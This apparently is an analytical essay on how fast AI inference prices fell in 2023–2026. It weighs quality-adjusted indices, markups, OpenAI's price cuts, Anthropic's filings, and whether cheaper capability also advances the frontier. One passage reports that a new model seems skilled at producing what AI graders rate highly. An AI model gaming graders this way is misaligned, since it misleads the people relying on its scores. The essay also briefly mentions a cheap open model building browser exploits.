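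List prices show a much slower decline when they aren't adjusted for quality. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) sorts models into flagship, mid-range and economy tiers and finds sharply different price trends in each. Across all tiers, the median price of a million input tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026, roughly a fourfold fall each year. But the median model of 2026 is also far better than that of 2023, so a buyer who wanted only the old quality could have saved much more.

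Zhu, a researcher at Oxford, adjusts for quality across the whole market. The study combines scores from 64 benchmarks into a single capability estimate for each model and then fits an equation of this form:

log(price per token) = constant + β × capability + effect of the month

Here β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model. The month effects show how the price of a model of constant capability changes over time. Between January 2025 and July 2026, they fell by 0.51 a year in natural logarithms (95 percent interval 0.11 to 0.89), which means the price fell by about 40 percent a year, or 1.7-fold.

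Over the same months, the price of models already on sale fell only 7 percent a year. Companies rarely cut the price of an old model. They release a better one at a similar price, so tracking the same models from month to month won't capture most of the fall in the price of a given level of capability.

A fall of 1.7-fold a year is still far less than 13-fold. One reason for the gap is that Zhu gives every model on sale equal weight, including poor bargains, while Emberson and Roodman follow only the cheapest way to reach each score. That can't explain the whole gap, because when Zhu tracked the cheapest model above a fixed capability, the price per token still fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the threshold. Emberson and Roodman also count savings from using fewer tokens, they price very different capability levels, and their data start in 2023. Nobody has worked out how much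 each of these differences contributes.

How much people use each model could also matter. For 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, Zhu found that quality-adjusted prices fell about sevenfold in 2025 with each model weighted equally, and over 20-fold when heavily used models counted for more. This check can't replace the main result because it covers only one year and one marketplace and uses a different version of the equation. But it suggests that equal weighting understates how fast prices fell for many buyers.

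Prices fall unevenly in Zhu's results. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, and was caused by models new to the data, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. A few months of data can therefore make prices seem to be collapsing or to have stopped falling. The data also end at about the time of Luna's 80 percent price cut.

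The first version of Zhu's paper put the fall in prices at 0.73 a year, compared with 0.51 in the revised version. The first version included August 2026, the only month with prices taken from live web pages instead of archived copies. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median change was zero. The August drop came from the change in source, and the revised version leaves that month out of the main result.

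The first version also claimed that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu has since withdrawn this claim, which some readers will have seen quoted as evidence against the whole trend. In the revised paper, the per-task price rises 31 percent a year in logarithmic terms if the series starts in April 2025, rises 79 percent if it starts in September 2025, and falls 48 percent if it starts in March 2026. The estimation windows also differ in length, and every interval includes zero. The data on token use come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months.

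Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest option at some point in Epoch's data between April 2025 and July 2026. So the per-task results neither confirm nor contradict the 13-fold estimate.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a test score, counting all tokens | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| Epoch AI | Cheapest price per token at a test score | Up to February 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
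| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | Median input price, with no adjustment for quality | 2023–2026 | About 4-fold |
| Zhu | Average price per token at constant capability | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

The argument for a fast takeoff starts from the price of a given level of performance, so the 13-fold figure fits its first premise best. A typical company's AI bill should fall by less, because such companies don't search the whole market every week.

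### Altman's 150-fold figure

Altman's 150-fold figure for the fall from GPT-4 to GPT-4o already looked too high on output prices alone. The prices in Epoch AI's data, which average input and output, show by how much:

| Model | Price per million tokens | Fall from GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $37.50 | |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $7.50 | 5-fold |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | $0.26 | 144-fold |

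The figure is 30 times too high for GPT-4o. It fits GPT-4o mini, but that model is in a lower tier than GPT-4, so the gap between their prices per token partly reflects the difference between the models, not just a fall in prices over time.

Comparing a large model with a small one is fair when both reach the same score, and Epoch does so deliberately. But GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4 on only some tests. It scored higher than GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, but it did not reach GPT-4's score on MMLU.

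By the end of May 2024, the cheapest model that matched GPT-4's MMLU score was Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19, a 17-fold fall in price. On GPQA Diamond, Gemini 1.5 Flash already beat GPT-4 at $0.13, a fall of almost 290-fold. Both 17-fold and 150-fold are therefore believable figures for the fall in the price of "GPT-4 performance" over that period, depending on which test is used.

Switching between large and small models can also hide progress. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports a 600-fold fall in list price from GPT-3 in June 2020 to Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, or about fourfold a year. Gemini 2.0 Flash is a much better model than GPT-3, so this understates how much the price of GPT-3's capabilities fell. In Epoch's data, the price of matching GPT-3's MMLU score fell from $60 in November 2021 to 7 cents in October 2024, or about tenfold a year.

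The same study found input prices ranging from 1 cent per million tokens to $150 for o1-pro, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. With a 15,000-fold spread, a careless choice of starting and ending prices can easily affect the measured trend more than several years of real change.

### Training towards the test

All the quality-adjusted estimates assume that a test score means the same thing in 2026 as it did in 2023. It might not, because developers may accidentally train a model on the test questions, or design its training around the kinds of problems in the tests they know people care about. Epoch AI thought that designing training around benchmarks had become more common since 2024. If a cheap new model scores as well as an expensive old one but is worse at everything else, the estimates overstate how much the price of the older model's ability has fallen.

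Zhu tried to find out how much this matters. Ten of the benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones, and Zhu could test nine of them for signs that they behave differently for models released in different years. Six showed such signs, in a way consistent with newer models having seen the questions. Models from different years also differ in other ways, so this isn't proof.

Removing those six benchmarks hardly changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but it slowed the estimated fall in price. If the capability estimates are taken at face value, the rate slows from about 2.4-fold a year to 1.5-fold. Under the method Zhu chose in advance, it slows from 1.7-fold to 1.4-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimate changed because a price index depends on the size of the gaps between models, which a leaderboard can exaggerate even if it ranks every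 model correctly.

Training towards tests is unlikely to explain most of Epoch's 13-fold figure. It can make a given level of ability look cheaper than it is, but this only inflates the yearly rate if the exaggeration grows, because a constant exaggeration lowers the price at the start and the end by the same proportion. At 13-fold a year, the price of a given score falls about 2,200-fold in three years. If the tests were accurate at the start, but by the end the ability cost twice as much as it appeared to, the real fall would be about 1,100-fold, or about tenfold a year. If it cost ten times as much, the real fall would be about sixfold a year.

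Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* likewise concludes that the practice can't explain the whole result. The strongest check would be to price models on private questions that developers have never seen, and to repeat this every quarter with new questions.

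## Finding out why a price fell

The argument's second premise is that AI prices fall because of technical progress. They could also fall because companies accept smaller profits or larger losses. To tell these causes apart, it helps to write the price of a task as a product:

price of a task = markup × price of computation × computation per task

The product of the last two factors is the provider's cost, so a markup below one means the provider is selling at a loss. Changes in the factors also multiply. If the markup halves, computation gets 1.5 times cheaper, and a task needs a third as much computation, then the price falls ninefold.

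### What moves each factor

Competition usually pushes the markup down, and investors can let it drop below one by paying for the losses. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion and its revenue at $13.07 billion, relying on the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting of its accounts. But total costs include research and training, so the loss doesn't show that OpenAI sold its answers for less than they cost to produce.

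The price of computation falls when chips improve or when providers use them more fully. A chip costs about the same whether it is busy or idle, so a provider that keeps its chips busy 80 percent of the time instead of 40 pays about half as much for each useful calculation. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes load balancing, which keeps chips busy, at every scale from choosing a data centre to dividing work among the cores within a chip.

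Computation per task has the most ways to fall. The computation a model needs for each token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so a smaller model needs less. Developers can make a small model unusually good by distillation, or training it on the outputs of a larger one. They can also build a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or train a model to reason more briefly, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 by rewarding efficiency as well as success.

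Better serving software helps too. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all at once, which takes less time than writing them one by one. Caching stores work the model has already done so that it can be reused. Suppose an agent makes 30 requests to GPT-5.6 Luna during a task and resends the same 100,000 tokens of history each time. Without caching, that input would cost 60 cents at Luna's current price. Under the caching terms that Willison (2026) quotes, storing the tokens costs 1.25 times the normal input price and rereading them costs a tenth of it. The bill would drop to about 8 cents, even though the list price per token hadn't changed.

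### The MIT estimate

The most careful attempt to separate these factors is *The Price of Progress*, an MIT study by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) that first appeared in November 2025. They collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 using archived copies of a price-tracking website, always taking the cheapest provider. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on three tests: GPQA Diamond, a mock AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering. This gave 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

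For each test they fitted this equation:

log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score is ln(score / (1 − score)). It stretches the scale near the top, so going from 90 to 95 percent counts as a bigger improvement than going from 50 to 55. The coefficient β₂ measures how the price changes over time for a fixed score. The main sample leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a sensible buyer would ignore it.

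On that sample, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year overall. This is lower than the 13-fold estimate in Epoch AI's later report, and far below the extremes in Epoch's 2025 analysis. They give three reasons for the gap with the 2025 analysis. They counted the tokens models actually used, they included many more models, and their data start later, after a period when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The last reason is doubtful, because Epoch found that prices fell faster after January 2024 than before.

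Gundlach and colleagues ran the same regression on open-weight models alone to remove the effect of competition. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so many companies sell access to the same one and none can charge much more than it costs to run. If the ratio of price to cost stays close to one for these models, their prices track costs. The researchers then divided out the yearly improvement in hardware, which they took to be 1.43-fold. The remainder is algorithmic efficiency, broadly defined to include better training data and distillation.

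| Test | Yearly fall, all models (90% interval) | Open models only | Open models, hardware divided out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4–11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2–9.6) | 3.2-fold (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3–25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9–11.3) | 3.3-fold (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7–32.2) | Too few models | |

The ratio between the first two columns of results is an estimate of how much markups fell. So the yearly fall splits like this:

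- GPQA Diamond: 5.3 = 1.15 (markup) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (efficiency)
- Mock AIME: 11.7 = 2.5 (markup) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.3 (efficiency)

Efficiency is the largest factor in both cases. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for 70 percent of the price fall on GPQA Diamond and just under half on the mock AIME. The estimated efficiency gains are nearly identical on the two benchmarks, but the uncertainty intervals are so wide that this could be chance.

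The threefold figure depends on which models are in the sample. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year. Hardware improved faster than that, so by this measure computation per task rose slightly. The researchers argue that developers also build models for other purposes, such as speed, so a model that seems poor value on one test may be good at something else. That is reasonable, and buyers can always choose the model that is the best value. Still, leaving out every model that failed to improve on its predecessors tends to make the trend steeper.

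The hardware adjustment is less of a problem. The title of the source Gundlach and colleagues use gives a 30 percent yearly rise in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.3. They read it as a 30 percent yearly fall in hardware costs, which is a factor of 1/0.7 = 1.43. Using 1.3 would raise the efficiency estimate to about 3.5-fold.

It is riskier to attribute the whole difference between open and closed models to competition. Closed developers might have made faster technical progress on mathematics, in which case the 2.5-fold markup factor for the mock AIME partly reflects efficiency gains. However, there is some direct evidence of competition. For scores between 40 and 60 percent on GPQA Diamond, the price of closed models dropped suddenly while the price of open models did not.

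The same study found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a test *rose* 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even as tokens get cheaper. If the price per token falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the cost of the record rises tenfold. Part of the apparent progress on GPQA Diamond came from this extra spending, since scores rose only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test fixed. The difference was smaller on the other two tests. The trend in record costs is based on only seven models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the others.

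### Why catching up is faster than getting there first

Other estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves are higher. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated about sixfold a year, with a very wide range. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, estimated 16- to 60-fold a year for matching a level of capability that some model has already reached.

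These estimates look further from the MIT figure than they are, because they concern the computation needed to *train* a model of a given ability, while the MIT figure concerns the computation needed to *run* one. Gundlach and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the computation needed to run a model rises with the square root of the computation used to train it. If the rule held exactly, a sixfold saving in training would correspond to a 2.4-fold saving in running the model, and a 16- to 60-fold saving would correspond to a 4- to 8-fold one, which would put the MIT estimate of threefold between the two. The rule is rough, and it ignores changes in how long models reason. Developers can also choose to depart from it by training a small model for longer than usual, which costs more upfront but makes every later answer cheaper.

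Catching up should be faster than reaching a level for the first time. The first developer doesn't know which approach will work, and will often use a bigger model or much longer reasoning than the task turns out to need. Later developers know that the level is reachable and have some idea how to reach it. They can try to remove the waste one piece at a time.

Developers can also train a smaller model on the first model's outputs, which is called distillation. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters is the first to reach some score, and distillation then lets a model with 20 billion match it. If both write equally long answers, computation per task falls about 20-fold. But nobody could have distilled the small model before the large one existed, so this reduction is weak evidence of how hard the next level will be to reach.

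In the MIT results, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation or mixture-of-experts designs may be more common among the better models. Companies can also charge a premium for a new ability, which would produce a similar pattern, so the steep initial fall isn't all due to efficiency.

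Distillation also makes it harder to separate the factors, because it can affect markups as well as computation. A competitor who distils an expensive model can sell something similar for less, which puts pressure on the original developer to cut its prices. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic earns revenue from customers who use the outputs of its Claude models for distillation, and has been trying to limit the practice. The share of its revenue that comes from these customers is not public.

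### How much a change in markup matters

The MIT method assumes that hosts of open models have stable markups. Anyone who starts from the prices of closed models has to make an assumption about markups too, and the answer is very sensitive to it. Suppose the price of a task falls tenfold in a year and computation gets 1.43 times cheaper:

| Markup at the start | Markup at the end | Implied fall in computation per task |
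|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 1 | 1.7-fold |
| 2 | 1 | 3.5-fold |
| 2 | 2 | 7-fold |
| 0.5 | 1 | 14-fold |
| 1 | 4 | 28-fold |

The same tenfold fall in price can therefore come with almost no gain in efficiency or with an enormous one. Sceptics of the price trend usually have the top rows in mind, where companies give up profits to win customers, but the bottom rows are just as possible. If a company stops selling at a loss while its prices keep falling, its costs must be falling even faster.

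Markups matter much less over long periods, because a company can't keep cutting them. If a company went from charging 5 times its costs to charging only its costs within a single year, that would account for most of a 13-fold fall in price, and other causes would account for only a 2.6-fold fall. If the same change were spread over three years of 13-fold annual falls, other causes would account for a fall of about 7.6-fold a year. So a price war can account for most of the fall in one quarter, but it is unlikely to explain the whole trend since 2023.

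### OpenAI's 80 percent cut

OpenAI's price cut of 30 July 2026 is a good test case because the company explained its reasons in unusual detail. The cut came three weeks after the GPT-5.6 models launched, while such cuts often come months after a launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a developer changing the price of a closed model.

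OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the lower prices to better models, better serving software and better management of context. It gives figures for two of the gains, the 20 percent saving from Sol's work on the serving software and a rise of more than 15 percent in token-generation efficiency from improved speculative decoding. If these don't overlap, the cost falls to 0.80 / 1.15 = 0.70 of what it was, a saving of 30 percent.

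The table shows what would happen to OpenAI's markups if that saving applied equally to all three models. The launch prices are the ones Willison quotes.

| Model | Launch price per million tokens, input / output | Price from 30 July | Change in price | Change in markup |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sol (flagship) | $5 / $30 | $5 / $30 | None | Up 44% |
| Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | Down 20% | Up 15% |
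| Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | Down 80% | Down 71% |

A 30 percent saving more than covers Terra's price cut, but on a logarithmic scale it covers less than a quarter of Luna's. The rest has three possible explanations. OpenAI may have made other large savings on Luna, it may have launched Luna at a price at least 3.5 times its cost, or it may now be selling Luna at a loss.

OpenAI does mention other savings, and says load balancing alone "dramatically reduced" its serving costs, without giving a figure. But if better load balancing helped Sol and Terra as much as Luna, it can't explain why their prices fell by so much less. OpenAI also says the new prices reflect "years of improvements", but most of those must already have existed when it set the launch prices three weeks earlier.

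Competition explains the pattern better. Axios reported that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices, and The Decoder made the same connection in its headline, *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*. Gundlach and colleagues found that, as of November 2025, open models offered most of the best bargains at low and middle prices, while closed models held most of the top scores. OpenAI cut prices most where open models were strongest, slightly in the middle, and not at all at the top.

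The same percentage cuts took effect that day on Amazon's cloud service, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). This is weak evidence that the size of the cut was a commercial decision, since savings from OpenAI's own load balancing wouldn't automatically carry over to Amazon's data centres.

OpenAI probably made real savings and then chose to cut Luna's price by much more than the savings it had measured. The price fall could still reflect real technical progress. If Luna's launch price was several times its cost, that progress had already happened, and OpenAI lowered the price later. Luna would look cheaper than the technology allows only if OpenAI sold it at a loss.

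OpenAI's comparison of Luna with older models depends heavily on Luna's price cut. The company says that Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task, a 17-fold fall in a year. At Luna's launch price, the figure would have been about 30%, a 3.3-fold fall.

### What Anthropic's accounts show about selling below cost

Anthropic's prices seem to average more than 3.5 times cost, which makes a launch price at that multiple more plausible, even in an industry known for losing money. The company published its accounts to sell shares to the public, first in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and then in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November.

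The half-year figures below come from Tom's Hardware's breakdown of the filing in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The third-quarter revenue is from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The third-quarter compute bill is the nine-month total in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) minus the first-half bill.

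| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn | $16.96bn |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | $9.86bn |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% | 58% |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.02bn | $2.38bn | |
| Revenue divided by serving cost | 1.1 | 6.8 | |

Taken at face value, Anthropic's average markup rose sixfold in a year. The markup had probably been below one not long before. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025), relying on reporting by The Information, gives a gross margin of minus 94 percent for 2024, which means the company spent $1.94 on servers for every dollar of revenue, a markup of about 0.5.

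The serving cost is the least certain number in the table. Anthropic uses a single pool of chips for training, research and serving customers, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company doesn't disclose how it divides the cost among them. If it counted too much of the pool as research, the true markup would be lower. But in the first half of 2026 revenue was 1.8 times the *entire* compute bill, so customers as a group paid more than the cost of the compute that served them, however Anthropic divides the bill. The totals don't show whether this was also true in the first half of 2025, when the entire bill was twice the revenue.

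The serving cost also leaves out the fees Anthropic pays to cloud companies for reselling Claude. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates these fees at about 16 cents per dollar of such sales in 2025, and says the company books them under sales and marketing. Counting all partner fees and marketing as costs lowers the markup for the first half of 2026 to about 2.9, compared with just over 1 a year earlier.

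On either measure, shrinking markups can't explain why Anthropic's prices fell over that year. Suppose Anthropic's price for a fixed level of performance fell fivefold. If its markup rose sixfold, the cost of supplying that performance would have fallen 30-fold, or about 14-fold on the more cautious figures. Not all of that fall would be technical progress. Anthropic says customers wanted more than it had the compute to supply, so it was under little pressure to lower prices. Its mix of products and customers also changed as revenue grew 14-fold.

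An average can also hide products that lose money. Someone on a flat monthly subscription who runs Claude all day might cost far more than they pay, while companies that pay by the token make up the difference. Anthropic's accounts also can't be used to work out OpenAI's margin on Luna or what Chinese developers earn. Anthropic's compute bill may itself understate the full cost of the computing. Amazon and Google supply much of it and are also large investors in the company, so they might be giving it a favourable price, though there is no direct evidence that they are.

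Computation became more expensive for Anthropic in the third quarter. CNN Chile reports that the company bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, and that this was a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million. Chips improve every year, but when they are scarce a provider can pay more for the same computation. If prices to customers fall while computation is getting more expensive, dividing the fall by a steady 1.43-fold hardware gain will underestimate the improvement in efficiency.

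Anthropic nonetheless released cheaper models that quarter. According to Tom's Hardware, the company says that Opus 5.5 costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, and that it achieved this "while preserving our margins". If so, this price cut, unlike Luna's, came mostly from technical improvements.

Anthropic made an operating loss over the first nine months of 2026, so even if it serves every customer at a profit, it depends on investors to help pay for training and research. If investors' money ran out, Anthropic could keep selling its existing models at today's prices, but it would have less money to develop new ones. Prices for a given level of performance fall mainly because developers release new models.

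## Comparing the price of old capabilities with progress at the frontier

The argument's third premise is that the progress that makes AI cheaper also makes the best AI better. Testing this premise requires tracking performance and its cost separately.

### Two ways for AI to improve

In November 2026 the technology site VentureBeat planted five kinds of bug in a working program of about 8,400 lines. It asked four models to repair them, with three attempts at each. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* gives the results:

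| Model | Attempts passed, out of 15 | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | $1 | $0.25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 | $10 | $2.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | $29 | $3.22 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 | $89 | $8.90 |

These four rows form a small cost–performance curve, which shows the best result each budget could buy on one date. Near the top of the curve, one more pass tripled the cost. That pass may have been luck, because Opus also passed ten attempts, for about $33, when VentureBeat allowed it up to 100 steps per attempt instead of 70. None of the four models fixed the hardest bug, in which two faults hid each other.

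A price fall moves the curve at a point that some model has already reached. Next year, nine passes might cost $3. Frontier progress extends the far end of the curve, for example with a model that can fix the double fault. Either can happen without the other, as in this invented example of the best score available for each budget:

| Budget per task | Today | A year later, if prices collapse and the frontier stands still | A year later, if the frontier races ahead at constant prices |
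|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $0.10 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| $1 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| $10 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| $100 | 60% | 60% | 90% |

Suppose the price of a 60 percent score falls from $10 to 10 cents, but a 61 percent score isn't available at any price. Someone who tracked only the price of a 60 percent score would conclude that AI was progressing rapidly, even though the best available score hadn't improved. If that price instead stayed the same while $100 bought a score that didn't exist a year earlier, they would miss the progress.

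Cheap old capabilities can matter a great deal even if frontier capabilities don't improve. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It relied on security fixes that the developers had published but users hadn't yet received. Attacks like these used to take either a lot of time and expertise or special access to a frontier model.

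### When cheaper AI also means better AI

The best reason to expect old capabilities to get cheaper as the frontier advances is that a buyer can spend the savings on better answers. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a chart of the model's scores on the AIME. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 percent to about 80 percent, or roughly 30 points for each tenfold increase. If o1 had been ten times more efficient to run, a 20 percent score would have cost a tenth as much, and the money previously needed for 20 percent would have bought about 50 percent.

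Some savings carry over to training. Developers improve reasoning models through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The model uses inference to make those attempts, so a developer that can run it more cheaply can afford more of this training.

Falling prices do not imply progress at the frontier when the saving applies only to old capabilities. Distillation is the clearest case, because it needs a larger model that already has the ability. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that models below some size are probably too small for strong general abilities however developers train them. Efficiency gains also don't advance the frontier where extra spending no longer improves performance. If spending $100 gets no higher a score than spending $10 does today, a tenfold efficiency gain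 would save money without raising the top score.

Followers can therefore make rapid progress without moving the frontier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model scored 160 on a cybersecurity capability index in October 2026. This score falls between those of two OpenAI models from March and April, so open models were six to seven months behind. If they stay that far behind, they will keep improving at a low price, but the pace of the frontier will depend on other models.

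The releases of November 2026 show both kinds of progress. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the company's new flagship beat the previous one by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. On an internal test of long office projects, it scored 6.2 points higher with 22 percent fewer output tokens. OpenAI also cut its token prices by 20 percent, so the output cost for that test fell to 62 percent of its previous level (0.8 × 0.78). If these figures are right, a single model improved on both capability and price, as the third premise predicts.

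OpenAI's comparison with its main rival is less convincing. OpenAI says Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5 percent of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that Fable ran at its maximum reasoning setting while Astra ran at "xhigh". Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model. Fable's high cost at its maximum setting is a poor guide to what a sensible buyer would pay for a slightly lower score.

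Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that in most of OpenAI's charts the two companies' top scores are similar, but OpenAI's models reach any given score for far less money. OpenAI chose the charts, so the true cost gap is probably smaller. But if the pattern roughly holds, much of Astra's advantage over its rivals is its lower cost. He also says that most feedback on the model is negative, partly because it often misjudges what the user wants and seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. A cheap high score from such a model may therefore be worth less than the same score from its predecessor.

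### The ARC-AGI-1 example

People often illustrate falling prices with ARC-AGI-1, the older of the puzzle benchmarks mentioned earlier. They usually compare a December 2024 version of OpenAI's o3, which cost about $3,000 a task, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 98 percent for $0.52 a task in February 2026. By that comparison, the price fell almost 5,800-fold in fourteen months.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, verified the end point. The starting point is less reliable because OpenAI never sold that version of o3, so its cost is an estimate, and estimates have varied widely. OpenAI was also demonstrating what a model could do with an extravagant amount of computation, and a more wasteful first run makes the later fall in price look larger.

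A comparison of three runs is more informative, because it separates the two axes:

| Date | Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, at a cheaper setting | 75.7% | $200 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 72.8% | $0.674 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The first two rows show the 300-fold drop in cost that Altman called "nuts", and little else changed between them. Between the last two, the cost fell by less than a quarter, but the share of failed tasks dropped from 27 percent to 2 within about three months. Both of those results cost well under a dollar. Tracking only the price of a 73 percent score would miss most of this improvement.

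ARC-AGI-1 can't measure much more progress at the frontier, because a model that already scores 98 percent has only two points left to gain. Measuring further progress takes harder tests, such as ARC-AGI-3. On that test, the change to the software around GPT-5.6 Sol described earlier nearly tripled the model's score with a sixth of the output tokens, but the score was still below 40 percent. This is good evidence that cost and capability are linked, since one piece of engineering improved both, though people had to find it first.

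### Does new capability cost more and more to run?

In the MIT study, the cost of running the record-holding model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as old capabilities got cheaper. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this is a lasting problem, but Epoch AI disputes his argument.

Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so a developer who wants the benefit has to pay for more inference. He also thinks reinforcement learning gives poor returns by itself. In the second panel of OpenAI's o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in this training raised the AIME score from about 33 percent to about 66. A hundredfold increase in inference had gained about 60 points, nearly twice as many. Gaining 60 points from training alone would therefore take about two increases of that size, or 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as much computation.

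A developer can spread the cost of training over every customer, but has to pay for inference each time the model is used. If further progress depends mostly on longer outputs, developers will pay for each new ability every time someone uses it, and spending on training will produce less progress than it used to.

Epoch agrees that for problems a model can already solve with enough inference, buying more inference is often more efficient than doing more reinforcement learning. It also agrees that the harder tasks that reinforcement learning makes solvable tend to need more steps. But it thinks the extra inference cost is temporary. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, but that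 is still an annual rate of about fivefold.

Epoch estimated that the price of a given AI capability generally falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, somewhat below the 13-fold estimate it published seven months later. At a 10-fold annual decline, software that cost $50,000 to build with the first AI capable of it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

Epoch is also sceptical of the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and the slopes come from only a few data points. A better training method can also change the slope. In one set of experiments, run at a much smaller scale than o1, each increase in computation improved one method more than twice as much as a common alternative.

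I think Epoch is right about the training data being thin, but its reply on costs only partly answers Ord.

Someone who needs the newest ability can't wait a year for its price to fall. Suppose each year's new level of ability costs ten times as much to run at launch as the previous year's did, and the price of each level then falls tenfold a year. If this year's level costs $100 per task, it will cost $10 next year, but next year's level will launch at $1,000 and the following year's at $10,000. In this example, the frontier becomes unaffordable even though old abilities keep getting cheaper.

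Whether AI is becoming less affordable depends on what people would charge for the same work, since they also charge more for longer tasks. Suppose a one-hour task costs $100 in wages and $3 with AI, and a better model can then do a two-hour task, which would cost $200 in wages, for $6. The AI bill has doubled, but AI is as affordable as before relative to human labor. Ord's worry applies if the bill rises to something like $30, because then AI's cost is growing faster than the length of the task.

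Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, found that for tasks at the limit of what models can do with 50 percent reliability, using a model costs about 3 percent as much as using a person. AI's relative cost could therefore rise about 33-fold before the two cost the same. That would take a little over three years if the relative cost tripled every year, and about eighteen months if it rose tenfold every year. The margin is smaller if the 3 percent covers a single attempt and half of attempts fail, because each success then costs 6 percent on average, and someone still has to check which attempts succeeded.

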